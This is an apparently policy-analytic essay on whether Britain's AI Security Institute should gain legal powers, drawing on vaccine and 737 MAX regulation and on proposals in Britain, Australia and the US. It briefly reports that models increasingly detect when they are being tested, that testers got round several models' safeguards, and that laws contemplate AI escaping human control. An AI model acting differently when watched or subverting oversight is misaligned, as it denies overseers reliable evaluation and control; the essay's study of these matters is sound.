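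The MHRA had years of experience in assessing vaccines and the legal power it needed. Regulation 174 of the Human Medicines Regulations 2012 allowed the temporary supply of an unlicensed medicine in a pandemic, so Parliament did not have to debate a new power during the crisis.

The agency could also correct its decisions. It authorised AstraZeneca's vaccine on 30 December 2020 and kept collecting reports of side effects. On 7 April 2021, after reports of rare blood clots, the government's vaccine advisers recommended that healthy adults under 30 be offered a different vaccine. This change came 98 days after the authorisation, and the vaccine remained available to everyone else.

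### The Boeing 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) saved time by using the manufacturer's expertise. It had long allowed aircraft makers' engineers to check parts of a design on its behalf. Around 1,500 Boeing employees had this role, supervised by an FAA office with a few dozen staff. The arrangement is attractive because the engineers who design an aircraft know it better than any official could.

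The FAA certified the 737 MAX in March 2017. The aircraft had new software, MCAS, which could push the nose down if a single sensor indicated that the plane was climbing too steeply. Boeing made MCAS more powerful during development, and an international panel of regulators later found that the FAA had not known enough about how it worked.

On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor triggered flight-control software on a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX in Indonesia, and the plane crashed, killing 189 people. In December FAA analysts estimated that, without a fix, there could be about 15 more fatal crashes over the lifetime of the MAX fleet. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. On 10 March 2019, 132 days after the first crash, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed and killed 157 people. The FAA grounded the aircraft three days later, after China and the EU had already done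 so.

The US House transportation committee concluded in September 2020 that Boeing had withheld crucial information and that Boeing employees acting for the FAA had conflicts of interest. The agency's dependence on Boeing is a clear example of capture. Rost argues that all oversight assumes the overseer can independently evaluate what it oversees. The FAA kept its legal power but gave up much of its ability to check how Boeing's software worked.

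A shortage of experts does not fully explain slow regulation. After the first Boeing 737 MAX crash, the FAA had its own estimate of the danger and still did not ground the aircraft.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Vaccines and aircraft differ from frontier models in important ways. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology, argues that a comparison can still be useful when two fields differ. It can show why a policy that worked in another field would fail for AI.

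The MHRA had a clear measure of whether the Pfizer vaccine worked. Of the 170 people in the trial who fell ill with Covid-19, 162 had received the placebo. Aviation regulators can also set numerical limits on how often a part may fail. Bengio and colleagues write that computer scientists cannot yet give comparable assurance that an AI system will avoid a particular harmful behaviour. More reviewers alone would not solve this problem, because it requires better science.

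A vaccine also stays the same after approval, whereas developers keep changing their AI models. The US Food and Drug Administration partly addresses this problem for medical devices that use AI by letting manufacturers seek approval in advance for planned changes. This works when the manufacturer can predict the changes, but a developer often cannot say what a more capable model will be able to do. By early 2025 the agency had authorised more than 1,250 devices that use AI, but according to Rost none of them used generative AI, the kind that includes chatbots.

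A vaccine cannot tell whether it is in a trial, whereas Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly can.

AISI could still learn from the MHRA's method. AISI has often received a model only days before launch. If developers gave it several earlier versions during training, it could build the right tests and find the main weaknesses earlier, leaving less to do before launch. It would still have to check the final version, which may behave differently.

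### Ways to act before the evidence is complete

Governments can agree in advance on a trigger, a measurable event that leads to a particular response, so that they debate the response before an emergency begins. Several have chosen the amount of computing used to train a model as the trigger. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) explains that dangerous abilities would be a more direct trigger, but people often discover them only after training. Computing can be measured beforehand, and governments can raise the threshold over time so that it covers only the largest models.

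Such a trigger can stop reflecting how dangerous a model is. Belfield assumed that progress would keep coming mainly from larger training runs, and accepted that the case for his proposals would otherwise be much weaker. Developers have since found that they can also improve a model's results by letting it use more computing power while it answers. A training threshold does not count that additional computing power.

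Other triggers depend on what a model can do. Many developers have made "if-then commitments", promising to add certain safeguards if a model reaches a certain level of ability. In 2025 several developers could not rule out that their new models had reached such a level, so they added the safeguards as a precaution. The first edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) also describes a stricter version, in which the developer must show that a model is safe before releasing it, so the burden of resolving uncertainty falls on the developer.

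The main objection to voluntary commitments is that the company decides whether it has met its own conditions. At the beginning of 2026, OpenAI's framework required it to halt further development of a model at the "Critical" level until its safeguards met a specified standard, but OpenAI judged whether they did. A law could give that decision to someone else, but its trigger might still come too late. A trigger tied to AISI's Zero Energy range, for example, would have given no warning, because the success rate there jumped from zero to 100% between two OpenAI models.

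Parliament can also put a broad duty in law, such as requiring developers to reduce serious risks, and leave the tests and other technical details to separate standards. Experts can revise these standards in months, without waiting for a new law. The EU has done roughly this with its AI Act and code of practice.

Broad wording alone doesn't keep a law up to date. Lawmakers tried to make the US Copyright Act of 1976 fit any technology, but home video recorders and digital streaming led to disputes they had not foreseen, according to *Law Proofing the Future*. Somebody has to keep interpreting a broad duty, which gives a good deal of power to the people who write the standards. Elected politicians will seldom understand the details, and many of the people who do will work for the companies being regulated.

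Some governments rely on "soft law", meaning codes and standards that no court enforces, instead of legal duties. Marchant, in *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem*, favours this for AI but calls it "the worst form of governance, except for all the others". Companies can decline to take part. More than two dozen had signed the EU's voluntary code by December 2025, but Meta had not. The AI Act's duties still apply to Meta, so its refusal matters less than it would under soft law alone.

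Emergency powers let ministers act first and seek Parliament's approval afterwards. Under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, the British government can make regulations in a serious emergency. Parliament must approve them within seven days of receiving them, and they lapse after 30 days. Parliament can also pass laws quickly, as it did with the Coronavirus Act in March 2020, six days after ministers introduced it.

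Ministers may use emergency powers too readily, or without knowing enough to use them well. The American order of June 2026 against foreign users of Anthropic's models, for example, also caused American customers to lose access. Emergency powers speed up decisions without improving them, so they are most useful to a government that already has expert advice.

An expiry date makes a mistake in a law less permanent. In the invented example, if an expiry date cut the harm from a wrong rule from 100 to 50, the slow learner could act after 4.2 months instead of 6.2, and the total harm would fall from about 29 to 19. This is close to Collingridge's own solution, to prefer decisions whose mistakes people can discover and correct quickly and cheaply. Most of the temporary powers in the Coronavirus Act were due to expire after two years, and the House of Commons could vote every six months on whether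 to keep them.

Croy objects that easily corrected decisions cost more, and that early in a technology's life nobody can tell how much flexibility is worth paying for. A company may put off expensive safety work if it expects a rule to expire. Legislators may renew a bad law out of habit, or fail to renew a good one. The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which gave companies legal protection for sharing information about cyber-attacks, lapsed at the end of September 2025 because Congress had not agreed to extend it. Congress restored it about six weeks later.

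## Should the institute gain legal powers, or should a separate regulator hold them?

Triggers, broad duties and emergency powers are useful only if somebody has the authority to apply them. In Britain that could be AISI, an existing regulator, a new one or a minister. By early December 2026 the government had not decided which, although it had begun to add AI to a cyber security law. Peers, MPs, campaigners and the head of one developer had also made proposals, and a government could combine several of them.

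| Proposal | Who would hold the power | Supporters | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep AISI advisory | Existing regulators | The UK government | Current policy |
| Give AISI a role in law | AISI, alongside existing regulators | Lord Tarassenko and other peers | Amendments, probably unsuccessful |
| Create a regulator that the institute advises | A new regulator for frontier AI | The Australian government | Policy announcement, no draft law |
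| Create one regulator for all AI | The single regulator | Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights | Recommendation to the government |
| Require independent evaluators | The government, using the evaluators' findings | Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | Outline of a possible US law |
| Prohibit superintelligent systems | The government | Alex Sobel, a Labour MP | Bill without government support |

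### What the British government plans

Narayan set out the government's plans on 12 October in a speech at Imperial College London and a statement to Parliament. Most of the plans would make British organisations harder to attack. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, reported that two pilot schemes had used frontier models to find and fix 1,352 weaknesses in the software of 18 government departments, and announced an urgent extension of the work. A central monitoring service had also helped cut the government's time to fix a known weakness from 50 days to eight, according to Infosecurity Magazine. AISI, the National Cyber Security Centre and the culture department would plan how the state should respond when an AI agent causes serious harm.

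He was much less definite about the law. Ministers were "considering" how the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill could deal better with AI, for example by getting organisations to report near misses. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies how AI affects society, objected that there was "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers", according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards in the face of advanced AI*. She added that a duty to report incidents might fall only on the victims, such as power and water companies, and not on the companies whose AI caused the harm.

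Polo's description was accurate at the time, but a week later, on 19 October, the government tabled an amendment on AI incidents. The amendment would help ministers learn how such incidents happen and prevent repeats, with detailed regulations and a consultation to follow, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. This was a change of policy, because in February a minister had asked an MP to withdraw an amendment on AI risks on the grounds that the bill was "technology-agnostic", according to the parliamentary record in TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 15*.

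Commentators disagree about how widely the new clause would apply. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, wrote that the clause would let ministers inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require them to test their models and sanction those that refused. She argued that a developer could fall under the bill as a "critical supplier" if an energy company used its model. The government's own examples of critical suppliers are more ordinary, such as firms that sell chemicals to water companies, according to the law firm Travers Smith's summary, *The UK's new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill*.

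In *Cyber security*, Miller described a narrower clause, which MPs had debated in late November. Under it, he wrote, the government may gather information when an incident results from a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent, but companies report near misses voluntarily, if at all. When Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, asked the minister for an example of what the clause would cover, he said he might have to write to her.

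Smith opposes the clause and Miller wants a stronger one, so each has a reason to stress one side. Both could be partly right, because a clause can allow ministers to make wide-ranging regulations and still change very little until they make them. If that is the case here, Polo's complaint about the lack of a new power is out of date, but developers still have no new duty and no date by which to expect one.

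### Keep the institute advisory

A minister told the Lords, in a debate recorded by Westminster Brief, that the government thinks existing regulators should control how organisations use AI, informed by AISI's findings. Under this approach, AISI would remain a research laboratory rather than become a regulator.

This arrangement has much to recommend it. Parliament could order a developer to hand over a model, but a law cannot easily compel all the help that makes a test informative. Testers also need the developer's engineers to switch off the filters, explain odd results and answer questions at short notice. Engineers are more likely to do this willingly for scientists who will help them fix a weakness than for inspectors who may use the answers to justify a fine. AISI's recruits also came to do research, and some might leave if the job turned into preparing legal cases.

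Critics reply that good cooperation helps little if the developer can ignore the results. On 16 June a peer told the Lords that AISI had found ways around the safeguards of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos models before launch, including some that might have let a user get instructions for making dangerous substances. The peer said that Anthropic released the models anyway, and that AISI should have the power to delay or prevent such a launch. According to Westminster Brief, the minister answered that AISI had tested both models and that the government had advised companies about the risks.

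The peer's example is weaker than it sounds, because AISI got round the safeguards of all 22 models in one large exercise. A power to stop any launch with such a flaw would have stopped every one of them. A sensible power would need a higher threshold, such as a flaw that gives novices reliable help with a weapon. But this objection only affects how the power should be written. Supporters of the advisory model have not explained what should happen when AISI finds a much worse flaw and the developer launches anyway.

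### Give the institute a role in law

Lord Tarassenko, an engineer who sits in the Lords as an independent, tabled three amendments to the cyber security bill to give AISI statutory powers, according to Mondaq. One concerned providers of digital services such as cloud computing, who already have to manage security risks. If their service relied on "an AI product or service", they would have had to follow guidance from AISI as well as from the Information Commission, the data protection regulator (UK Parliament, *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee*, 2026).

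Other peers wanted AISI to have different functions. Baroness Kidron proposed letting AISI or the Information Commission bring a small digital company under the rules if its service posed a risk out of proportion to its size. Baroness Harding proposed letting either body ask a company for a progress report after a serious incident.

These three changes would have given AISI's advice more force and given AISI some information about incidents. But they would not have given it a right to obtain models, so it would still have needed Anthropic's consent to test Mythos 5.1. Kidron and Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, tabled an amendment to find out whether the bill covered generative AI models.

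The peers also faced a procedural obstacle, because a Grand Committee of the House of Lords does not hold votes. A single objection can stop an amendment there, so its sponsor normally withdraws it and tries again at a later stage. According to Miller, by the time MPs debated the bill in late November, its AI clause gave the government the power to gather information. He mentioned no role for AISI, so the attempt to give it statutory powers had probably failed.

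A fuller statute could go much further than these amendments. It could let AISI demand models, training records and developers' own test results, and specify when during training it may do so. AISI would then get models while developers still had time to change them, and its access would no longer depend on good relations. A developer that refused would be breaking the law, and the refusal would be hard to hide from Parliament and the public.

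Legal powers would create more legal work for AISI. A company could ask a court to overturn a demand it thought unreasonable, so AISI would need lawyers, formal rules for handling evidence and a reason for every request. A small institute could lose weeks of testing to one dispute. But a power can be useful even if AISI rarely uses it. A developer that knows it will eventually have to hand over a model has less to gain by stalling, and both sides can settle the details informally.

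### Create a regulator, with the institute as its technical arm

Australia has chosen to put testing and enforcement in separate bodies. On 10 November its government announced that it would legislate for "frontier AI" companies that want to operate in the country. Piper Alderman lists six duties. Companies would have to:

- maintain security controls at every stage of development and use;
- identify and manage serious risks from their models;
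- allow independent evaluation of the models;
- notify the government rapidly of incidents;
- publish their safety and security frameworks and keep them up to date;
- respond to new standards and rules as the technology changes.

A new regulator would enforce these duties with "significant penalties", and the Australian AI Safety Institute would supply it with technical expertise.

The design would legally require developers to let the institute evaluate their models, so the institute would not need to negotiate access. Another body would decide on penalties, which would keep the institute out of enforcement. The security duty also covers development, so it would apply while a developer was still using a model only internally.

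Much depends on details the government has not settled. It could define a frontier company by the computing power used in training, by what its models can do or by its revenue. It has not said who will carry out the evaluations, how they will protect trade secrets, what it means by "rapidly" or whether company directors could face penalties personally.

The announcement also left open whether a company's own reports could be used against it. Parliament's AI committee recommended wider "limited use" protections, which restrict how the authorities may use information that a company volunteers about an incident. Without them, a developer might look less hard for misbehaviour, since anything it found could lead to a fine. If the protections were too generous, a careless company could avoid punishment by reporting its own failures. The government has agreed to explore the idea but did not include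 it in the announcement.

Neal Swaelens, who heads Manifold Security, told Infosecurity Magazine that governments should pair compulsory reporting with oversight of what agents do while they run, and the Medicare intrusion supports his view.

A weakness of the Australian plan is that it needs expertise in two bodies when the field has too few experts, though the regulator would mostly need investigators and lawyers, who are much easier to find than people who can test frontier models. A regulator that could not understand the institute's findings would have to take them on trust, and handing over evidence takes time. Britain could save time by giving the powers to an existing regulator, such as Ofcom, and letting AISI advise it.

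### Create one AI regulator under a comprehensive Act

In September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights, drawn from both Houses of Parliament, called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator. It wanted the law to match the "scale and seriousness of threats posed to human rights", as quoted by Mondaq.

The committee considers a wider range of harms than AISI does, including bias, which Kyle removed from AISI's remit in 2025. A job applicant treated unfairly by an AI system may not know whether an equality body, a data protection regulator or neither would handle a complaint. A single regulator would give such people one place to complain. It could also oversee general-purpose models, which no sector regulator clearly covers.

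However, AI in a hospital scanner has little in common with AI in a mortgage application. A single regulator would need to know about medicine, finance, policing and much else, or work through the existing regulators and risk duplicating their work. The government has already rejected a similar idea for cyber security. According to Mondaq, Lord Birt proposed an Office for Cyber Resilience because the bill covers only 12 sectors and spreads responsibility among many regulators, but ministers prefer to leave responsibility with those regulators.

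Time is the bigger problem. A bill that covers every use of AI gives every industry something to dispute, and the EU took more than five years from its first proposal to enforceable rules on general-purpose models. The next King's Speech is unlikely before late 2027. Supporters could answer that Parliament doesn't have to give the regulator all its duties at once. A short Act could establish it and cover developers of frontier models first, and later Acts or regulations could add the rest. That would be close to Australia's plan, but with scope to extend the regulator's remit.

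### Require independent evaluators

On 30 November, the day Burnham responded to the AISI directors' letter, Amodei published an outline of a possible American law. Common Dreams (2026), a progressive news site, summarised it. Developers would have to assess the risks of an advanced model before training it or using it internally. Independent testers would examine the models, and the government could block those it judged unsafe. Other evaluators would work inside the companies with "employee-like access". A company might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop a more capable one.

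AISI usually sees a finished or nearly finished model. An evaluator inside the company, by contrast, could watch how staff train a model and what they use it for, and compare the company's public statements with what its engineers know. The waiting period could also give testers far longer than the few days AISI often gets before a launch.

Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project think approving models one at a time cannot work because nobody can reliably tell how dangerous a model will become. They think such a system could let companies carry on as before "with a stamp of approval". Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety non-profit, said the proposed waiting periods would still let AI progress accelerate dramatically.

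The first of these objections applies mainly to evaluators who certify models as safe. Evaluators could instead report their findings and leave the decision to the government, as AISI does. An evaluator who cannot prove that a model is safe may still discover that it is dangerous, or that the company has ignored its own rules.

Evaluators who spend every day in a company may also come to see things its way, particularly if the company chose and pays them. Twenty American organisations, including Consumer Reports and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, addressed this risk in a letter to Senate leaders on 16 September. ARI, which published the letter (ARI, 2026), joined them in asking for compulsory, independent audits against standards that the government sets. A public body such as AISI could choose and train the evaluators, and move them between companies every year or two.

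State law in America has begun with disclosure. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents to the state. They must also explain how they use outside assessors, but the Act as signed did not require them to hire any. These disclosures let the public see which companies invite outside scrutiny, but a company can comply by stating that it uses no outside assessors.

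Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal think tank, liked many of Amodei's proposals but doubted that Anthropic would work to get them passed. He said its lobbyists had so far supported one federal bill, an industry draft from October that would have overridden some state AI laws and limited the government's power to block dangerous models. Amodei has promised to make the new proposals one of his top priorities. Bullock suggested that Congress test that promise by writing the proposals into a bill and asking Anthropic to support it.

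### Prohibit superintelligent systems

Sobel introduced his bill in September 2026. ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter rules, drafted it. According to Mondaq (2026), the bill defines a superintelligent system as one that can seriously damage national security because it is able to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective relevant human authorities". It would ban anyone from developing, deploying or operating such a system. The government would monitor and restrict "precursors", the resources and inputs that could help somebody build one, and would seek an international ban.

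Fines and recalls work only while the authorities are in control. If a system could defeat the police, the courts and the army, a penalty after the fact would come too late, so the law has to stop it from being built. People who think such a system is possible within a few years have a strong reason to prefer a ban to licensing models one by one.

But nobody can show that a system meets the bill's definition until it exists, and by then the ban has failed. In practice, the ban would therefore depend mostly on the rules on precursors. These might miss a dangerous model that needed less computing power if they covered only the largest training runs, but would stop ordinary research if they were too broad. The government would need expert testers to decide what the rules should cover, so a ban would increase the demand for AISI's work.

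A British ban would also do little about a system built in California or China. The bill tries to address this through the international agreement. In America, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a similar ban, along with a pause in advanced AI development until Congress passes safety rules. Amodei opposes both a ban and a pause, partly because he fears that authoritarian states would develop the technology first.

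Sobel had proposed a narrower measure in the spring. It would have given ministers an emergency power, or "kill switch", to shut down data centres and AI systems that posed a catastrophic risk. Eleven MPs backed it, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*. Data centres would have had to install the necessary equipment and hold regular exercises, but could have challenged an order in the High Court. Clement-Jones proposed similar powers in the Lords.

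The Cabinet Office rejected the idea of a kill switch, telling BBC News that Britain could not "simply turn AI off" and that people could still develop or misuse the systems elsewhere. That is true, but a switch could still stop an attack that ran on British computers. Ministers may object to the method more than the aim. *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026) reported on 4 September that ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that threaten national security. In ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*, Mark Boost, who runs the British cloud company Civo, supported a kill switch but said it "only solves half the problem". He argues that Britain's reliance on foreign suppliers already allows them to cut it off. He sells an alternative to those suppliers, but the loss of Mythos 5.1 lends his argument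 some support.

The Commons listed Sobel's bill for its second reading, the first debate on a bill's principles, on Friday 13 November. A bill without government time is unlikely to progress on these Fridays, because one MP's objection can stop any bill the House has not reached by 2.30 pm. Mondaq did not expect Sobel's bill to get much further. It had not become law by early December, and Burnham left a ban out of the plans he announced on 30 November.

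### Would powers cost the institute its access and staff?

Much of the argument about AISI is over this question, but there is little direct evidence. No major testing institute has yet moved from advising governments to enforcing rules, so nobody has seen how developers or staff would react to that change.

A lack of legal powers does not guarantee AISI access to models. It had no such powers over Anthropic in September and still did not receive Mythos 5.1, although a British power might not have changed that.

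Europe's experience also supports the case for an advisory institute. AISI had access to Mythos Preview before the public knew about it, while the EU's cyber security agency needed months of talks to begin testing Mythos 5. Anthropic may be warier of bodies close to a regulator. But the European agency is not the regulator, and AISI's relationship with Anthropic, which goes back to 2023, may explain the difference just as well.

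Medicines regulation suggests, however, that the power to block a product can encourage early cooperation. The MHRA could refuse Pfizer permission to supply its Covid-19 vaccine, so the company had good reason to share its data early. A developer that needed AISI's agreement to launch in Britain would likewise want testing to start early. But it would also have a reason to play down its model's faults, so AISI might get earlier access but less candid information.

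Amodei's outline is some evidence that one leading developer could accept compulsory testing, though Bullock's account of Anthropic's lobbying weakens that evidence. A company may also be more willing to accept a rule that binds its competitors too than a demand made to it alone.

The concern that legal powers would drive staff away seems even weaker. AISI's specialists accept low pay partly for the chance to influence policy, and legal powers would give their findings more influence. Some scientists would dislike the stricter evidence rules and slower publication, but AISI could limit the effect on them by employing separate legal staff. Expiring contracts look like a more immediate threat to its workforce than new powers.

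### Can one body both test and punish?

Many regulators both assess evidence and enforce rules. The UK's MHRA does this for medicines, and the US Food and Drug Administration does it for medical devices. Their scientists still appear able to judge evidence even though their colleagues can withdraw a product. A single agency can also act on a technical finding without first having to explain it to another.

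The factory inspectors of 1833, whom Narayan offered as a model, could at first make rules and sit as magistrates in cases under the Factory Act. Parliament took these powers away in 1844 but left the inspectors able to enter factories and prosecute. Britain thus decided that an inspector should not also be the judge, and the lesson for AISI is probably more about who decides the penalty than about who gathers the evidence.

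Aviation separates the functions further. The Air Accidents Investigation Branch, part of the Department for Transport, can require people to give evidence, but it investigates only to prevent future accidents and does not assign blame. The Civil Aviation Authority licenses airlines and enforces the rules. Pilots and engineers can therefore speak more openly to investigators, who are not building a case against them.

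This combination would suit AISI better than either extreme. Parliament could give it the right to obtain models and information, and leave fines, restrictions and withdrawals to a regulator. Developers would then have less reason to fear speaking frankly to the testers, but could not refuse to provide what the law required. The law would also have to specify what AISI may pass on to the regulator. If AISI had to share everything, the separation would give developers little protection. A complete ban on sharing, however, might leave a dangerous model on sale even though both bodies had followed the rules. The law could instead bar AISI from passing on information that companies volunteer, except in cases of serious and continuing danger.

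A separate regulator would slow the response by adding a handover between assessing a risk and acting on it. The delay would be small if the regulator had to respond to AISI's warnings by a fixed deadline and publish its reasons if it declined to act. Separation also would not prevent a failure like the Federal Aviation Administration's after the first 737 MAX crash, when the agency knew of the danger and did not act.

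### Can a medium-sized country bind foreign developers?

Parliament can impose duties on any company that serves British customers, as it did in the Online Safety Act, although enforcing them is difficult. Ministers have sometimes written as if British law applied only to companies based in Britain. De Wolfe's *Lords vote will make it illegal to supply AI chatbots* reports that the Lords voted by 203 to 148 to create new offences for companies that supply chatbots promoting terrorism. The Home Office minister Lord Hanson objected that the offences would apply only to companies based in Britain, but that limit was particular to those offences.

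Two cases suggest that companies are more likely to comply with a regulator when they have business to lose in its country. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. OpenAI, which wanted Italian customers, blocked ChatGPT in Italy, then restored it about four weeks later after adding privacy information and an age check. In October 2025 Ofcom fined 4chan, an American message board with little to lose in Britain, £20,000 for ignoring its requests for information. 4chan's lawyers said it would not pay, and it had already sued Ofcom in an American court. The large AI developers are much more like OpenAI in 2023 than like 4chan, although Italy had the advantage of enforcing a law that applied across the EU.

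Developers could also respond to strict rules by launching late. Smith blames regulation for such delays, citing research by the Centre for the Governance of AI which found that developers had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain and 11% in the EU, compared with the United States. But Britain has no general AI law, so other rules or commercial choices must explain much of its 7%. The EU has much stricter AI rules, yet its figure is only four percentage points higher. That gap may still widen, because the EU had been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on developers for less than three months when Smith wrote.

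Even a short delay in launching a model can matter for security. On 22 October governments and companies around the world shut down websites after AI models uncovered critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. A country whose defenders lacked the newest models that week would have been at a disadvantage. This is a good reason to give British testers a fixed deadline of a few weeks at most, after which a developer could launch unless the regulator had found a specific danger.

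Britain and Australia would have more influence over developers together than either has alone. If each accepted the other's evaluations, a developer would have to submit a model only once, and a developer that refused would lose access to both markets. Their existing agreement does not include this, and they would need compatible laws. Neither country has yet published a draft of such a law for developers.
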